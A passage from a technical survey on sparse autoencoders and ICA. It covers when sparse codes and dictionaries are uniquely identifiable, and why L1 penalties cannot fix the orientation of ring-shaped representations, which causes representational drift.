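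Sparsity is only one way to be non-Gaussian, as *σ-PCA* (2023) notes. *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning* (2016) calls sparse distributions such as the Laplace super-Gaussian, and points out that some ICA methods look for sub-Gaussian sources instead. In the two-source example at p = 0.8, the sources are far from sparse and the L1 penalty is lower on the wrong axes. An ICA method can still find the right axes by maximising the difference, in either direction, between the average fourth power of each coordinate and that of a Gaussian. This method would fail at p = 1/3, where the average fourth power of each source matches a Gaussian's, although L1 succeeds there.

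Adding an L1 penalty to a linear autoencoder with tied weights gives reconstruction ICA, a close relative of the SAE. Unlike ICA, an ordinary SAE has a ReLU, which makes the code a nonlinear function of the input. It also usually has more atoms than dimensions, so the theorem for a square A does not apply.

In language models, the advantage of SAEs over ICA has varied. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* compared the two on Pythia-70M, scoring each unit by how well a written description predicted its activations. The SAE's units generally scored higher, but by layer 4 they scored about the same as the ICA components, and in the final layer they offered little improvement over the alternatives. Because ICA converged slowly, it was trained on only about 4 million activation vectors. *ICA Lens* (2026) argues that ICA has lacked the tools developed for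 SAEs, such as stable fitting recipes and feature browsers, and builds a set of them.

### The limits of learning from unlabelled data

ICA can identify its sources because it assumes they are mixed linearly. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that recovering the sources is impossible in general without such assumptions. They call a representation disentangled if changing one factor behind the data changes only one coordinate of the representation.

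The theorem states that for two or more independent factors z whose joint distribution has a density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, yet every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z. If the factors are Gaussian, f can be a rotation. For other distributions, one construction is to stretch each factor until it is Gaussian, rotate the result, and then reverse the stretching.

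The same data could then have come from z or from f(z), with a different process generating the data from the factors in each case. A representation that separates the coordinates of z mixes those of f(z), and nothing in the data indicates which set is real. A penalty that depends only on the distribution of the activations has the same average for both, so it fails the invariance test, as L1 does for Gaussian sources.

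The theorem is consistent with ICA and the two-source example. If the true decoder is linear, the altered decoder that produces the same data from f(z) will generally be nonlinear, so a method restricted to linear decoders can rule it out. Gaussian factors are the exception, because f can then be a rotation, which keeps the altered decoder linear. The theorem also assumes that the factors have a density, which the sources in the two-source example lack because each is exactly zero with positive probability. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the theorem does not account for structure that real data may have. The theorem does imply that a method needs assumptions about both the model and the data. An SAE assumes a linear decoder and sparse features, and if the features are not sparse, the penalty can select the wrong code.

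Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders (VAEs) on seven image datasets with known factors, comparing six methods at six penalty strengths with 50 seeds for each combination. A VAE adds noise to the code and penalises it for departing from a standard Gaussian distribution. The seed and the penalty strength seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without knowing the true factors. The experiment shows that a penalty can achieve what it directly measures, here uncorrelated coordinates in the noisy code, without separating the factors. It is not direct evidence about L1, because none of the methods was an SAE.

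### L1 on the decoder's effects

Rhodes and Lee used L1 to set the orientation of a VAE's code, but applied it to the decoder rather than to the activations. Rotating a standard Gaussian leaves it unchanged, so that part of the VAE's objective does not determine the orientation. The noise does influence it, because the optimal network adds less noise in directions where the image changes quickly. This tends to align the coordinates with the local principal components, but does not fix the rotation between directions in which the image changes at the same rate.

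Their penalty is the L1 norm of the decoder's Jacobian, the table of how fast each pixel changes with each coordinate of the code. For a linear decoder, the Jacobian is the dictionary. The penalty favours coordinates that each affect few pixels, and has no direct effect on how many coordinates are active.

The arithmetic is the same as in the two-source example, with pixels in place of inputs. If one factor changes a pixel at rate 1 and another does not affect it, that pixel's row of the Jacobian is (1, 0), and a 45-degree rotation raises the row's L1 norm from 1 to 1.41. If both factors change the pixel at rate 1, the row is (1, 1), and the rotation lowers its L1 norm from 2 to 1.41. The penalty therefore separates factors that act on different parts of an image, but can mix factors that act on the same part. Rhodes and Lee expect it to help little with changes to the whole image, such as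 its brightness.

Rhodes and Lee tested the method on simulated images of three identical black dots, where the positions of the dots are the true factors. The dots are interchangeable, so moving any one of them changes the image at the same rate, and the noise does not favor representing them separately. Ordinary VAEs mixed the dots' movements, while those with the L1 penalty largely assigned different dots to different coordinates. When Rhodes and Lee measured disentanglement within a tenth of the full range of dot positions in each direction, their method scored significantly higher than six alternatives.

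The VAE with the Jacobian penalty did no better than an ordinary VAE over the full range of dot positions. The penalty is computed separately at each point of the code, so a coordinate can follow one dot in some images and a different dot in others without increasing the penalty. An SAE's linear decoder cannot switch in this way, because each atom has the same direction for every input.

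## When a sparse code is unique

Uniqueness can mean either that an input has only one sparse code for a known dictionary or that the data determine the dictionary, and neither implies the other.

### The code, given the dictionary

An example in the plane has three atoms, e₁ = (1, 0), e₂ = (0, 1) and their normalised sum, d = (1, 1)/√2. No single atom can produce the input (1, 0.5), but either of two pairs can with non-negative activations.

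| Active atoms | Activations | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ and e₂ | 1 and 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| e₁ and d | 0.5 and 0.71 | 2 | 1.21 |

The pairs have the same L0, but L1 selects the pair with the diagonal atom, even if the input arose as e₁ + 0.5e₂. The same happens at every input with two positive coordinates. If e₁ and e₂ are both active, replacing an amount m of each with √2·m of d leaves the reconstruction unchanged and lowers the L1 from 2m to 1.41m. The code with the lowest L1 therefore never has e₁ and e₂ active together, however often the two causes occur together in the data. The same input could also have arisen from e₁ and d, so no penalty on the code could select the true pair in both cases.

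Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, review conditions that rule out such ties. One condition uses the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. If two different codes produce the same input, their difference gives a combination of atoms that sums to zero, so the difference must have at least as many nonzero entries as the spark. At most one of the two codes can therefore have fewer than spark/2 active atoms, and a code that does is the unique sparsest code for its input. The three atoms in the plane have a spark of 3, so the guarantee covers only codes with one active atom.

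Finding the spark is at least as hard as finding the sparsest code. Coherence is much easier to compute. For atoms of length one, it is the largest absolute dot product between two different atoms:

μ = max |dᵢ·dⱼ|, over i ≠ j

If an input has an exact code with k active atoms and

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

then that code is both the unique sparsest code and the unique code with the lowest L1. The L0 half of this follows from a bound on the spark. Suppose p atoms, weighted by c₁ to c_p, sum to zero, and c₁ is the largest weight in absolute value. Taking the dot product of the sum with d₁ shows that |c₁| is at most μ(p − 1)|c₁|, so p must be at least 1 + 1/μ. In the three-atom dictionary μ is 0.71, and the bound again allows only one active atom.

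The coherence bound is too strict for SAEs of ordinary size. With n dimensions and m atoms, μ cannot be smaller than √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))). For 768 dimensions and 4,096 atoms, this is 0.033, so even with the best possible dictionary, the bound guarantees a unique code only for up to 15 active atoms. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained at this size use 40. Trained dictionaries also often contain pairs of nearly opposite atoms, because a unit cannot be negative and a second one is needed to represent the reverse direction. These pairs bring μ close to 1, where the bound gives no useful guarantee.

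The bound describes the worst case, and typical behaviour can be far better. Bruckstein and colleagues drew a random dictionary of 200 atoms in 100 dimensions. Its coherence was 0.424, so the bound guarantees success only for codes with one active atom. Its spark was 101, so any code with up to 50 active atoms was the unique sparsest one. They tried to find such codes by minimising L1 and by orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method that recomputes all the selected activations after each new choice. Both methods found the right code with up to about 26 active atoms, but beyond that they began to miss codes that were still unique. For 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the corresponding theory would allow well over 100 active atoms, but trained atoms are not random.

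The restricted isometry property (RIP) tests groups of atoms instead of pairs. A dictionary has this property at level δ if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most a given number of nonzero entries. Small groups of atoms then behave almost as if they were at right angles. If the property holds for 2k nonzero entries at any δ below 1, two codes with k active atoms each cannot produce the same input, because D cannot send their difference to zero. Candès and Tao showed that a level of 0.41 is enough for L1 to find the sparsest code. The three-atom dictionary fails the test for k = 2, since z = (1, 1, −√2) is not zero but Dz is.

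Checking the RIP directly is infeasible for large dictionaries. With 4,096 atoms and k = 40, there are roughly 10¹⁷⁰ groups of 80 atoms to examine.

### The dictionary, given the data

In theorems about dictionaries, a dictionary is unique if only the order and scale of its atoms can vary. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved an early uniqueness result. It assumes that no two codes with k active atoms produce the same input, that every input uses exactly k atoms, and that at least k + 1 inputs use each possible set of k atoms. It also excludes coincidences, such as k + 1 inputs from different sets lying in the same k-dimensional subspace. Any alternative dictionary and its codes must meet similar conditions. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, removed the conditions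 on the alternative, except for the limit of k active atoms per input.

The geometry is simplest when each input uses two atoms. Inputs that use atoms 1 and 2 lie in one plane, inputs that use atoms 1 and 3 lie in another, and the two planes meet in the line along atom 1. A second dictionary that also codes every input with two atoms has only a finite number of pairs. If enough inputs lie in the first plane, at least two that point in different directions must share a pair from the second dictionary, so that pair spans the same plane. The same argument applies to every plane, so the second dictionary must contain the same planes and, by a combinatorial lemma, the same atoms.

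This is why the inputs must cover many combinations of atoms. If atoms 1 and 2 only ever appear together, the data determine the plane they span but not their directions within it, so other pairs of directions in that plane can code the same inputs. The argument doesn't need every combination, but each atom has to appear in different enough combinations to be distinguished from the rest.

Covering every combination of k atoms is practical only for tiny dictionaries. With ten atoms and k = 2, there are 45 pairs, and Hillar and Sommer show that three random inputs per pair, or 135 in total, are enough. If the activations have to be chosen before the dictionary is known, their construction uses 4,050 inputs. With 4,096 atoms and k = 40, there are about 10⁹⁶ combinations, far more than the 512 million activation vectors Nelson and colleagues trained on. These input counts are sufficient but not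 necessary, so they don't show that a smaller sample must fail.

Hillar and Sommer use the theorem to explain a result from neuroscience modelling. Researchers compressed patches of natural images to half their size with a random matrix and trained a sparse code on the compressed patches. The learned atoms looked like noise, but correlating the units' activations with the original patches recovered the familiar edge-shaped atoms. If the sparse code of the compressed data is unique, it must match the code of the full patches, even though the atoms look different.

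These proofs require exact reconstruction and inputs that each use at most k atoms. *Dictionary Identification* relaxes the sparsity condition and needs far fewer inputs, but its conclusion is weaker. It assumes that the number of atoms, K, equals the number of dimensions. Each activation is nonzero with probability p, and the nonzero values are Gaussian, so some inputs may use every atom. If the atoms do not overlap too much, a constant times K log K inputs are enough to make the true dictionary a local minimum of the L1 criterion with high probability. For 100 atoms, K log K is about 460, while the formula for full coverage gives about 20 million inputs at k = 4.

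In a two-dimensional experiment with 1,000 inputs and p = 0.7, the L1 criterion had no minimum except the true dictionary and its reordered copy. The two-source example in the previous section, whose sources were +1 or −1 when active, had a false minimum at 45 degrees. Gaussian values remove this minimum because the average L1 norm of inputs with two active sources is then the same at every angle, while that of inputs with one active source is lowest at the true axes. *On the Local Correctness of L^1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning* (2011) extends the local result to dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions.

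### What one pass through an encoder cannot compute

A unique best code is of little use to an SAE if its encoder cannot compute it. For the three-atom dictionary and an input with non-negative coordinates x₁ and x₂, the exact code with the lowest L1 is

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

z₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

z₃ = √2·min(x₁, x₂)

Ordinary ReLU units can compute z₁ and z₂ in one pass, but no choice of W and b lets them compute z₃. A ReLU unit is linear wherever it is active, and the minimum bends along the diagonal x₁ = x₂, where the unit is active. A second pass can use z₁ to compute z₃ = √2(x₁ − z₁). For the input (1, 0.5), the first pass gives z₁ = 0.5 and the second gives z₃ = 0.71.

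Nelson and colleagues built an encoder of this type, following earlier work by Gregor and LeCun. Starting from z = 0, it repeats the step

z ← AbsTopK(Sz + W(x − b))

five times. AbsTopK keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, so activations can be negative and a feature no longer needs two opposite atoms. The learned matrix S lets each unit respond to the other units' activations, much as the residual does in iterative soft thresholding.

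### A stable dictionary can leave the codes open

Nelson and colleagues prove that two training runs could learn the same dictionary but produce different codes. They construct a dictionary in which two pairs of atoms span the same plane. The four atoms in the background section, which gave the input (2, 1) two exact codes, have this property. An encoder that uses one pair has the same reconstruction error as an encoder that uses the other, and the codes from both change smoothly with the input.

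The general construction places every atom in one k-dimensional subspace, which would be a very poor dictionary for a language model. It also allows any continuous encoder, including ones a single pass could not compute. So the theorem shows that agreement on the dictionary is not enough, but it doesn't show that trained SAEs have this fault.

Their positive result relies on an approximate form of the RIP. It takes the atoms active on one input together with those active on another, and requires the RIP for that combined set. Sets that never occur in the data don't matter. Two SAEs that both meet this condition have nearly the same dictionaries and codes, apart from order and sign, under a few further conditions:

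- Each atom appears in two active sets that share no other atom, and any two atoms also appear in separate, non-overlapping sets.
- The activations within each active set vary in all k directions.
- Each code has the activations that reconstruct best, given which atoms are active.
- The reconstruction error is small on every input.

The condition on active sets plays the same role as coverage in the older theorems but requires much less data. The differences between the two SAEs go to zero as the reconstruction error goes to zero.

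Nelson and colleagues later used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to help formalise the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. This exposed a gap in one proof. The original theorem assumed one sufficiently varied batch of inputs with the same active set in one SAE, but the proof also relied on those inputs sharing an active set in the other SAE. The corrected theorem requires the activations to fill a region of positive volume, which ensures that the inputs in some sufficiently varied batch share an active set in each SAE.

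The theorem requires a much smaller error than SAEs achieve on real activations. With k = 40 and inputs of length one, the error must be below about 0.007 on every input, even if all the other constants in the proof take their most favourable values. The paper's best SAE for the language model Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.148, which corresponds to an error of about 0.38. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining what stability depends on than for guaranteeing it in these SAEs.

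Measuring the approximate RIP raises a similar difficulty. For a set S of unit-length atoms, Nelson and colleagues compute

R(S) = (1/|S|) Σᵢ≠ⱼ (dᵢ·dⱼ)²

and they also use R as a training penalty. The combined set has up to 80 atoms, for which random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.10. A standard TopK autoencoder on Pythia scored 0.183, and the penalty reduced a signed version from 0.183 to 0.114. But R is an average, while the theorem depends on the worst combination. One duplicated pair among 80 atoms adds only 0.025 to R, yet it makes the code undetermined.

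### Experiments with a better encoder

Nelson and colleagues trained four kinds of SAE with different seeds, each with 4,096 units and k = 40. The "penalised" SAEs add the R penalty to AbsTopK, and the "multi-step" SAEs add the five-step encoder as well. The synthetic inputs combined 40 random atoms with positive or negative activations. The real inputs were activations from Pythia-160M and from DINOv2, an image model. To compute the overlap in the table, they matched the atoms of two runs' dictionaries, then divided the number of units active in both runs by the number active in either.

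| SAE | Synthetic: error | Synthetic: overlap | Pythia: error | Pythia: overlap | DINOv2: error | DINOv2: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.217 | 0.519 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.235 | 0.524 |
| Penalised | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.237 | 0.585 |
| Multi-step | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.191 | 0.356 |

On the synthetic data, AbsTopK learned fairly stable atoms, with an average cosine similarity of 0.935 between runs, but its codes overlapped by less than half. When orthogonal matching pursuit computed the codes from the same dictionaries, the overlap rose to 0.914, so most of the disagreement between codes came from the one-pass encoder. The multi-step encoder removed this disagreement and raised the atoms' similarity to 0.999. These scores compare runs with one another, not with the true dictionary. However,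 the data had an exact sparse code in a random dictionary, so two runs that agree this closely and reconstruct this well have very probably found that dictionary. TopK scored poorly partly because its non-negative units need two atoms for every feature in this set-up.

A harder synthetic test used clustered atoms, which overlap more. The multi-step encoder's codes still overlapped by 0.873, compared with 0.497 for the penalised SAE.

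On real activations, the multi-step encoder had the lowest error but the least stable codes and atoms. Its atoms had a similarity of 0.797 on Pythia and 0.807 on DINOv2. Codes from orthogonal matching pursuit also agreed less between runs than the SAEs' own codes did, for all four kinds of SAE and on both models.

Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining instability largely to optimisation, though they add that the SAEs may be too small to represent the data. Real activations may also lack an exact code with 40 active atoms in any dictionary of this size. Many dictionaries could then fit about equally well, and a more flexible encoder would give training more ways to reach a low error. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

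The R penalty made the codes more stable on DINOv2 but less stable on Pythia, where plain AbsTopK did best. Differences in stability had little to do with whether units matched known concepts. In a *SAEBench* test that predicts such concepts from a few units, all four kinds of SAE scored between 0.906 and 0.909 on Pythia.

### Recovering the true features

Measuring agreement between runs requires no assumption about how the data arose. Two theory papers from 2025 make such assumptions to analyze whether an SAE finds the true features, and their conclusions appear to conflict.

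Chen and colleagues prove that an SAE can recover all the feature directions in a model where each input is a non-negative sum of at most s of them. The model allows more feature directions than dimensions. The theorem covers a basic version of their training method, which adjusts biases during training, and the proof relies on a wide network to supply good starting weights.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues conclude in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) that full recovery of the features generally fails unless they are extremely sparse. Their SAE has no biases or L1 penalty, and its decoder is the transpose of its encoder. Each feature is active independently with probability 1 − S. For features whose directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, they state that the true directions minimise the reconstruction error, but show that the resulting activations can still be wrong.

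In one of their examples, three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and activations 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two largely cancel, so the input is (0.5, 0.2) and the SAE outputs (0.5, 0.2, 0). The SAE fails to recover the original activations, but no encoder could recover them, because the input contains only the difference between the two opposed features' activations.

Another example has three directions 120 degrees apart, with activations 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The directions sum to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every activation leaves the input unchanged. The sparsest non-negative code is therefore (0.4, 0.2, 0), and no method could recover the subtracted 0.3 from the input. The SAE outputs (0.3, 0, 0), which does not reconstruct the input. This additional error comes from the one-pass encoder.

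In both examples the SAE has the right dictionary but the wrong code. Chen and colleagues prove recovery of the directions, while Cui and colleagues require the activations to be right on every input, so the two results are compatible. They also differ in several assumptions.

| | Chen and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What must match the truth | Feature directions | Activations on every input |
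| Active features per input | At most s | No fixed limit |
| Biases | Adjusted during training | None |
| What the proof analyses | A training algorithm | The weights with the lowest error |

Cui and colleagues state their result for any SAE with at least as many units as features, but it fails for the three directions 120 degrees apart if the SAE has a fourth unit. Four ReLU units 90 degrees apart reconstruct every input in the plane exactly, but three units along the true directions do not.

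As S approaches 1, almost every input has at most one active feature, and the true directions reconstruct it exactly. Cui and colleagues prove that this solution is unique if the SAE has exactly as many units as features. With four units for the three features, the quarter-turn arrangement still ties with the true one at any angle. An L1 penalty would break this tie in favor of the true directions, because a lone feature has an L1 of 1 under them and a higher average L1 under the quarter-turn arrangement.

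The extreme-sparsity theorem also assumes that no two feature directions have a positive dot product. In d dimensions, at most 2d directions can satisfy this, so the theorem does not apply to a language model with many more features than that. If two feature directions have a positive dot product, a unit without a bias that detects one feature also responds when only the other is active. A negative bias can prevent this response if the dot product is small, which is one reason the bias rule of Chen and colleagues can succeed with far more features than dimensions.

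## Symmetries of the data: why L1 cannot choose a position on a ring

An L1 penalty can break a tie between two dictionaries when the true feature directions stand out in the data. If the inputs lie evenly around a circle, no direction stands out. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show that networks trained on such data can reach many different codes with the same reconstruction error and L1 penalty. They focus mainly on the representational similarity matrix (RSM), the table of dot products between the codes of every pair of inputs, which researchers use to compare networks with each other and with brains.

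### The ring model

The inputs are points on a circle of radius one, so the input at angle ψ is (cos ψ, sin ψ). In neuroscience, ψ could be the direction an animal is facing. The encoder has n units without biases, and their weight vectors have length one and point in evenly spaced directions:

θᵢ = φ + 360° × (i − 1)/n

The activation of unit i is

zᵢ = ReLU(cos(θᵢ − ψ))

A unit's response is 1 when the input lies in its preferred direction θᵢ and falls to zero 90 degrees away on either side, so each unit responds to half of the circle. Changing the gauge angle φ rotates all the preferred directions together and keeps the gaps between them the same.

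For any even n, every unit has a partner pointing the opposite way, and the pair encodes the input's coordinate along their shared axis. If each atom is 4/n times its unit's encoder direction, the pairs' contributions sum exactly to the input at every φ. Four is the smallest number of evenly spaced units that works. With three, only one unit would be active on parts of the circle, and its activation is the same 10 degrees to either side of its preferred direction.

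With four units and φ between 0 and 90 degrees, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the codes

(1, 0) → (cos φ, 0, 0, sin φ)

(0, 1) → (sin φ, cos φ, 0, 0)

Only the first unit responds to both inputs, so the dot product of the codes is sin φ cos φ. It rises from 0 at φ = 0° to 0.43 at 30° and 0.5 at 45°, then returns to 0 at 90°, where each unit has moved into the next one's place. Both codes have length one for every φ, so the angle between them falls from 90° at φ = 0° to 60° at φ = 45°.

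Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common score for comparing two RSMs, is 1 when they match. On the four inputs (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the RSMs of the networks at 0 and 45 degrees have a CKA of 0.82, although both networks reconstruct every input perfectly.

Turning the ring of units changes the dot products between codes, so it doesn't simply rotate the codes as a whole, which would leave those dot products unchanged. At φ = 0 the codes of the four inputs are all at right angles and span four dimensions. At φ = 45° the codes of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) add up to (0.71, 0.71, 0.71, 0.71), and so do the codes of (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the four codes span only three dimensions, and no rotation can reduce the number of dimensions. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that a symmetry of the data leaves the RSM unchanged only if it acts on the codes as a rotation or reflection. In the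 four-unit ring, if two inputs activate the same units, the dot product of their codes doesn't depend on φ, so the RSM changes only for pairs that activate different units.

### The average penalty

As with the Gaussian sources considered earlier, turning the units changes the L1 penalty on a single input but not the average over the data, which is what training minimises. For inputs spread evenly around the circle, one unit's average activation is

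(1/2π) ∫ cos t dt, from −π/2 to π/2, = 1/π

whatever its preferred direction. Four units therefore have an average L1 of 4/π, or about 1.27, at every φ. The penalty fails the invariance test, and raising λ cannot help, because it multiplies a difference of zero.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove this in a slightly different way. As the input moves around the circle, the total activation repeats every 360/n degrees. The full circle contains n whole repeats, so the average is the same wherever in the cycle it starts. The same argument applies to the sum of any power of the activations, including the squared penalty. It also applies to L0, because each unit is active on half of the circle at every φ.

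The result also holds when inputs vary in length. The activation of a ReLU unit without a bias is proportional to the input's length, so the average penalty is 4/π times the average length.

An objective that refers to the RSM directly cannot choose a position on the ring either. Similarity matching trains a code so that its dot products match the similarities between the inputs. Turning the ring changes which pairs of inputs match well and which match badly, but Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that the average mismatch stays the same. This objective also leads to tiling, in which each unit responds to one stretch of the ring. *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019) reports that the objective's best solution for a circle is a set of overlapping receptive fields shaped like truncated cosines.

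### A finite set of inputs

The proof requires data spread continuously and evenly around the circle. L1 does determine the code if the data consist only of the four inputs (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). All four have the same L1 penalty, cos φ + sin φ for φ between 0 and 90 degrees, so the average is lowest at φ = 0, where each input activates one unit. It is equally low at 90, 180 and 270 degrees, but these give the same code with the units in a different order.

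With more inputs, the preference becomes weaker and less specific. For four units, the average L1 varies with φ as follows.

| Evenly spaced inputs | Lowest average L1 | Highest average L1 | Best values of φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0000 | 1.4142 | Multiples of 90° |
| 8 | 1.2071 | 1.3066 | Multiples of 45° |
| 180 | 1.2731 | 1.2733 | Multiples of 2° |
| Full circle | 1.2732 | 1.2732 | All |

With eight inputs, the angles that minimize the penalty include both 0 and 45 degrees, whose RSMs differ most. The penalty rules out the angles in between but does not distinguish between these two codes. With 180 inputs, the penalty varies by less than 0.02% across angles.

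Uneven data affects which angle L1 favors only when the unevenness matches the spacing of the units. Suppose inputs are twice as common on the right half of the circle as on the left. Each half contains two whole repeats of the four-unit pattern, so the average penalty is still 4/π at every φ. But if the density of inputs is proportional to 1 + cos 4ψ, which peaks every 90 degrees, the average L1 is 1.19 when the units point at the peaks and 1.36 when they point midway between them.

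### Drift during training

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained autoencoders on two-dimensional Gaussian data to see whether networks learn such rings by themselves. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of inputs at each step, and weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights. Networks with four units learned the quarter-turn arrangement. Runs with different starting weights ended at different angles, and during a long training run the angle and the RSM kept changing.

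Neuroscientists see something similar in the brain and call it representational drift. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, defines it as long-term change in a representation after the loss or behaviour has become steady. On the ring, gradient noise causes the drift. Noise that disturbs the even spacing of the units raises the loss, so later steps correct it. But rotating the whole ring doesn't change the loss, so small rotations go uncorrected and add up to a random walk.

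Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, found the same kind of random walk in a model of the olfactory system. The network's own rotation symmetry caused the drift, and the RSM stayed stable while the code drifted. The ring is a harder case for monitoring because its RSM changes too.

Gradient noise doesn't always produce drift. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) proves that for one class of symmetries, it moves the weights towards a single point where the noise in different parts of the network balances. Noise could push the weights towards a particular angle only if it varied with the angle. It doesn't vary when the data is evenly spread, because rotating the network and the data together changes nothing.

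### Why the penalty left four units

The experiments with 15 units had three different outcomes.

| Batch size | L1 coefficient | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Units gather in four directions, and the ring keeps turning |
| 100 | 0 | Units stay spread out |
| 100 | 0.001 | Eleven units fall silent, and the other four form a ring |

A batch size of 1 makes the gradient very noisy, and that run also had a slightly higher learning rate. With the larger batch, the ring was reduced to four directions only when the L1 penalty was added. The three L1 runs that Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth display all ended with four active units, but the angles differed from run to run, so the penalty determined how many units were active but not which code they produced.

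The preference for four units follows from the L1 penalty and weight decay together. Suppose n evenly spaced units have encoder weights of length a and atoms of length b. Exact reconstruction requires ab = 4/n. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PathProx*, prove that when the sum of squared weights is as small as possible, the input and output weights of every ReLU unit have equal length. Then a = b = 2/√n. A unit's average activation is a/π, so the total for n units is

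n × (2/√n)/π = 2√n/π

This is 1.27 for four units and 2.55 for sixteen. The sum of squared weights is n(a² + b²) = 8 for any n, so weight decay alone does not favour any particular n. Adding even a small L1 penalty favours as few units as the reconstruction allows.

L1 also discourages duplicates. If two identical units replace one, balanced weights give each an encoder length of 0.71, and their activations add up to 1.41 times that of the single unit, which increases the L1 penalty. This explains why the L1 penalty silenced units, whereas noisy training left several active in the same direction.

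The derivation is only approximate for these runs. The balance theorem covers weight decay without L1. L1 alone would favour short encoder weights and long atoms, but its coefficient was a hundredth of the weight decay coefficient, so it probably disturbed the balance very little. Weight decay also makes the reconstruction somewhat too small, but by the same factor for every n.

Most SAEs do not favour small rings in this way, because they fix the atoms at length one or weight each activation by its atom's length. The average penalty of the ring is then 4/π for every n. With a more flexible encoder, adding units can lower the L1 penalty. If the encoder finds the code with the lowest L1 for each input, 16 atoms of length one reduce the average to about 1.01, because every input lies close to some atom. A one-pass encoder with negative biases can approximate such a code by giving each unit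 a narrower receptive field.

### How many units respond to each input

The number of units affects how much the RSM depends on φ. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth measure this by Δ, the difference between the highest and lowest cosine similarity that two given inputs can have as φ varies. For inputs 90 degrees apart, units that each cover half of the circle, and n a multiple of four,

Δ = (2/n) tan(π/n)

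| Units | Lowest similarity | Highest similarity | Δ | Average L1 with balanced weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.250 | 0.354 | 0.104 | 1.80 |
| 16 | 0.302 | 0.327 | 0.025 | 2.55 |

With 16 units, rotating the ring barely changes the representational similarity matrix (RSM), because units point in nearly every direction whatever the angle. Training with the L1 penalty produced the case in the top row, where the ambiguity is greatest.

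A large number of units doesn't remove the ambiguity if each one covers only a small part of the circle. Suppose each of 16 units responds to 45 degrees of the circle instead of 180. Almost every input then activates two units, as in the four-unit ring, and the similarity between two inputs 22.5 degrees apart again varies from 0 to 0.5 depending on φ. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth find that Δ depends mainly on the number of units multiplied by the width of their receptive fields, which is proportional to the number of units active on one input. A penalty that makes a ring's code sparser therefore tends to make its RSM more dependent on the angle. The effect was still visible when the receptive fields varied randomly in height.

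Spheres in higher dimensions can rotate in more ways. A rotation in d dimensions is described by d(d − 1)/2 angles, which is three for an ordinary sphere and 45 for d = 10. For units in opposed pairs, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth derived which entries of the RSM must change together, and the entries drifted in the predicted groups in networks trained with d = 3 and d = 10. They expect the number of units needed to suppress this variation to grow exponentially with the dimension of the sphere.

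### Rotated images

In the Gaussian experiments, the rotation symmetry is plain in the inputs. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also tested a case where it is hidden. They rotated one handwritten character from Kuzushiji-MNIST, a dataset of classical Japanese writing, in steps of 2 degrees to make 180 images. Each image has 784 pixels, but only the rotation angle varies between images. They chose a character with little symmetry of its own, because a round one would look the same at several angles.

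They then trained 1,000 autoencoders from random starting weights. Each had 32 ReLU units with trainable biases. Training used weight decay, a small L1 penalty and a little noise added to the weights, and continued long after the loss had stabilised. The units developed noisy, localised receptive fields that roughly tiled the rotation angles, and the number of active units varied between runs.

To estimate φ for each network, they plotted the highest activation of any unit at each rotation angle and measured the position of the peaks. Among the networks with 15 active units, the similarity between the codes of two images 25 degrees apart had a correlation of 0.76 with |φ|. Reconstruction loss was not significantly correlated with φ (correlation 0.03, p = 0.56). CKA between pairs of networks fell as the difference between their values of φ grew, with a correlation of −0.91 on normalised RSMs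 and −0.56 without normalisation. Networks with other numbers of active units showed the same dependence on φ.

This is good evidence that the ambiguity persists after training on less idealised data. But the images still formed an even ring by construction, and natural photographs rarely show an object equally often at every angle. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also found that rotating the character changed the RSMs of three standard image models, but they do not claim that the different representations in those models were functionally equivalent, and recognising objects may well depend on their orientation.

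### Whether the angle matters

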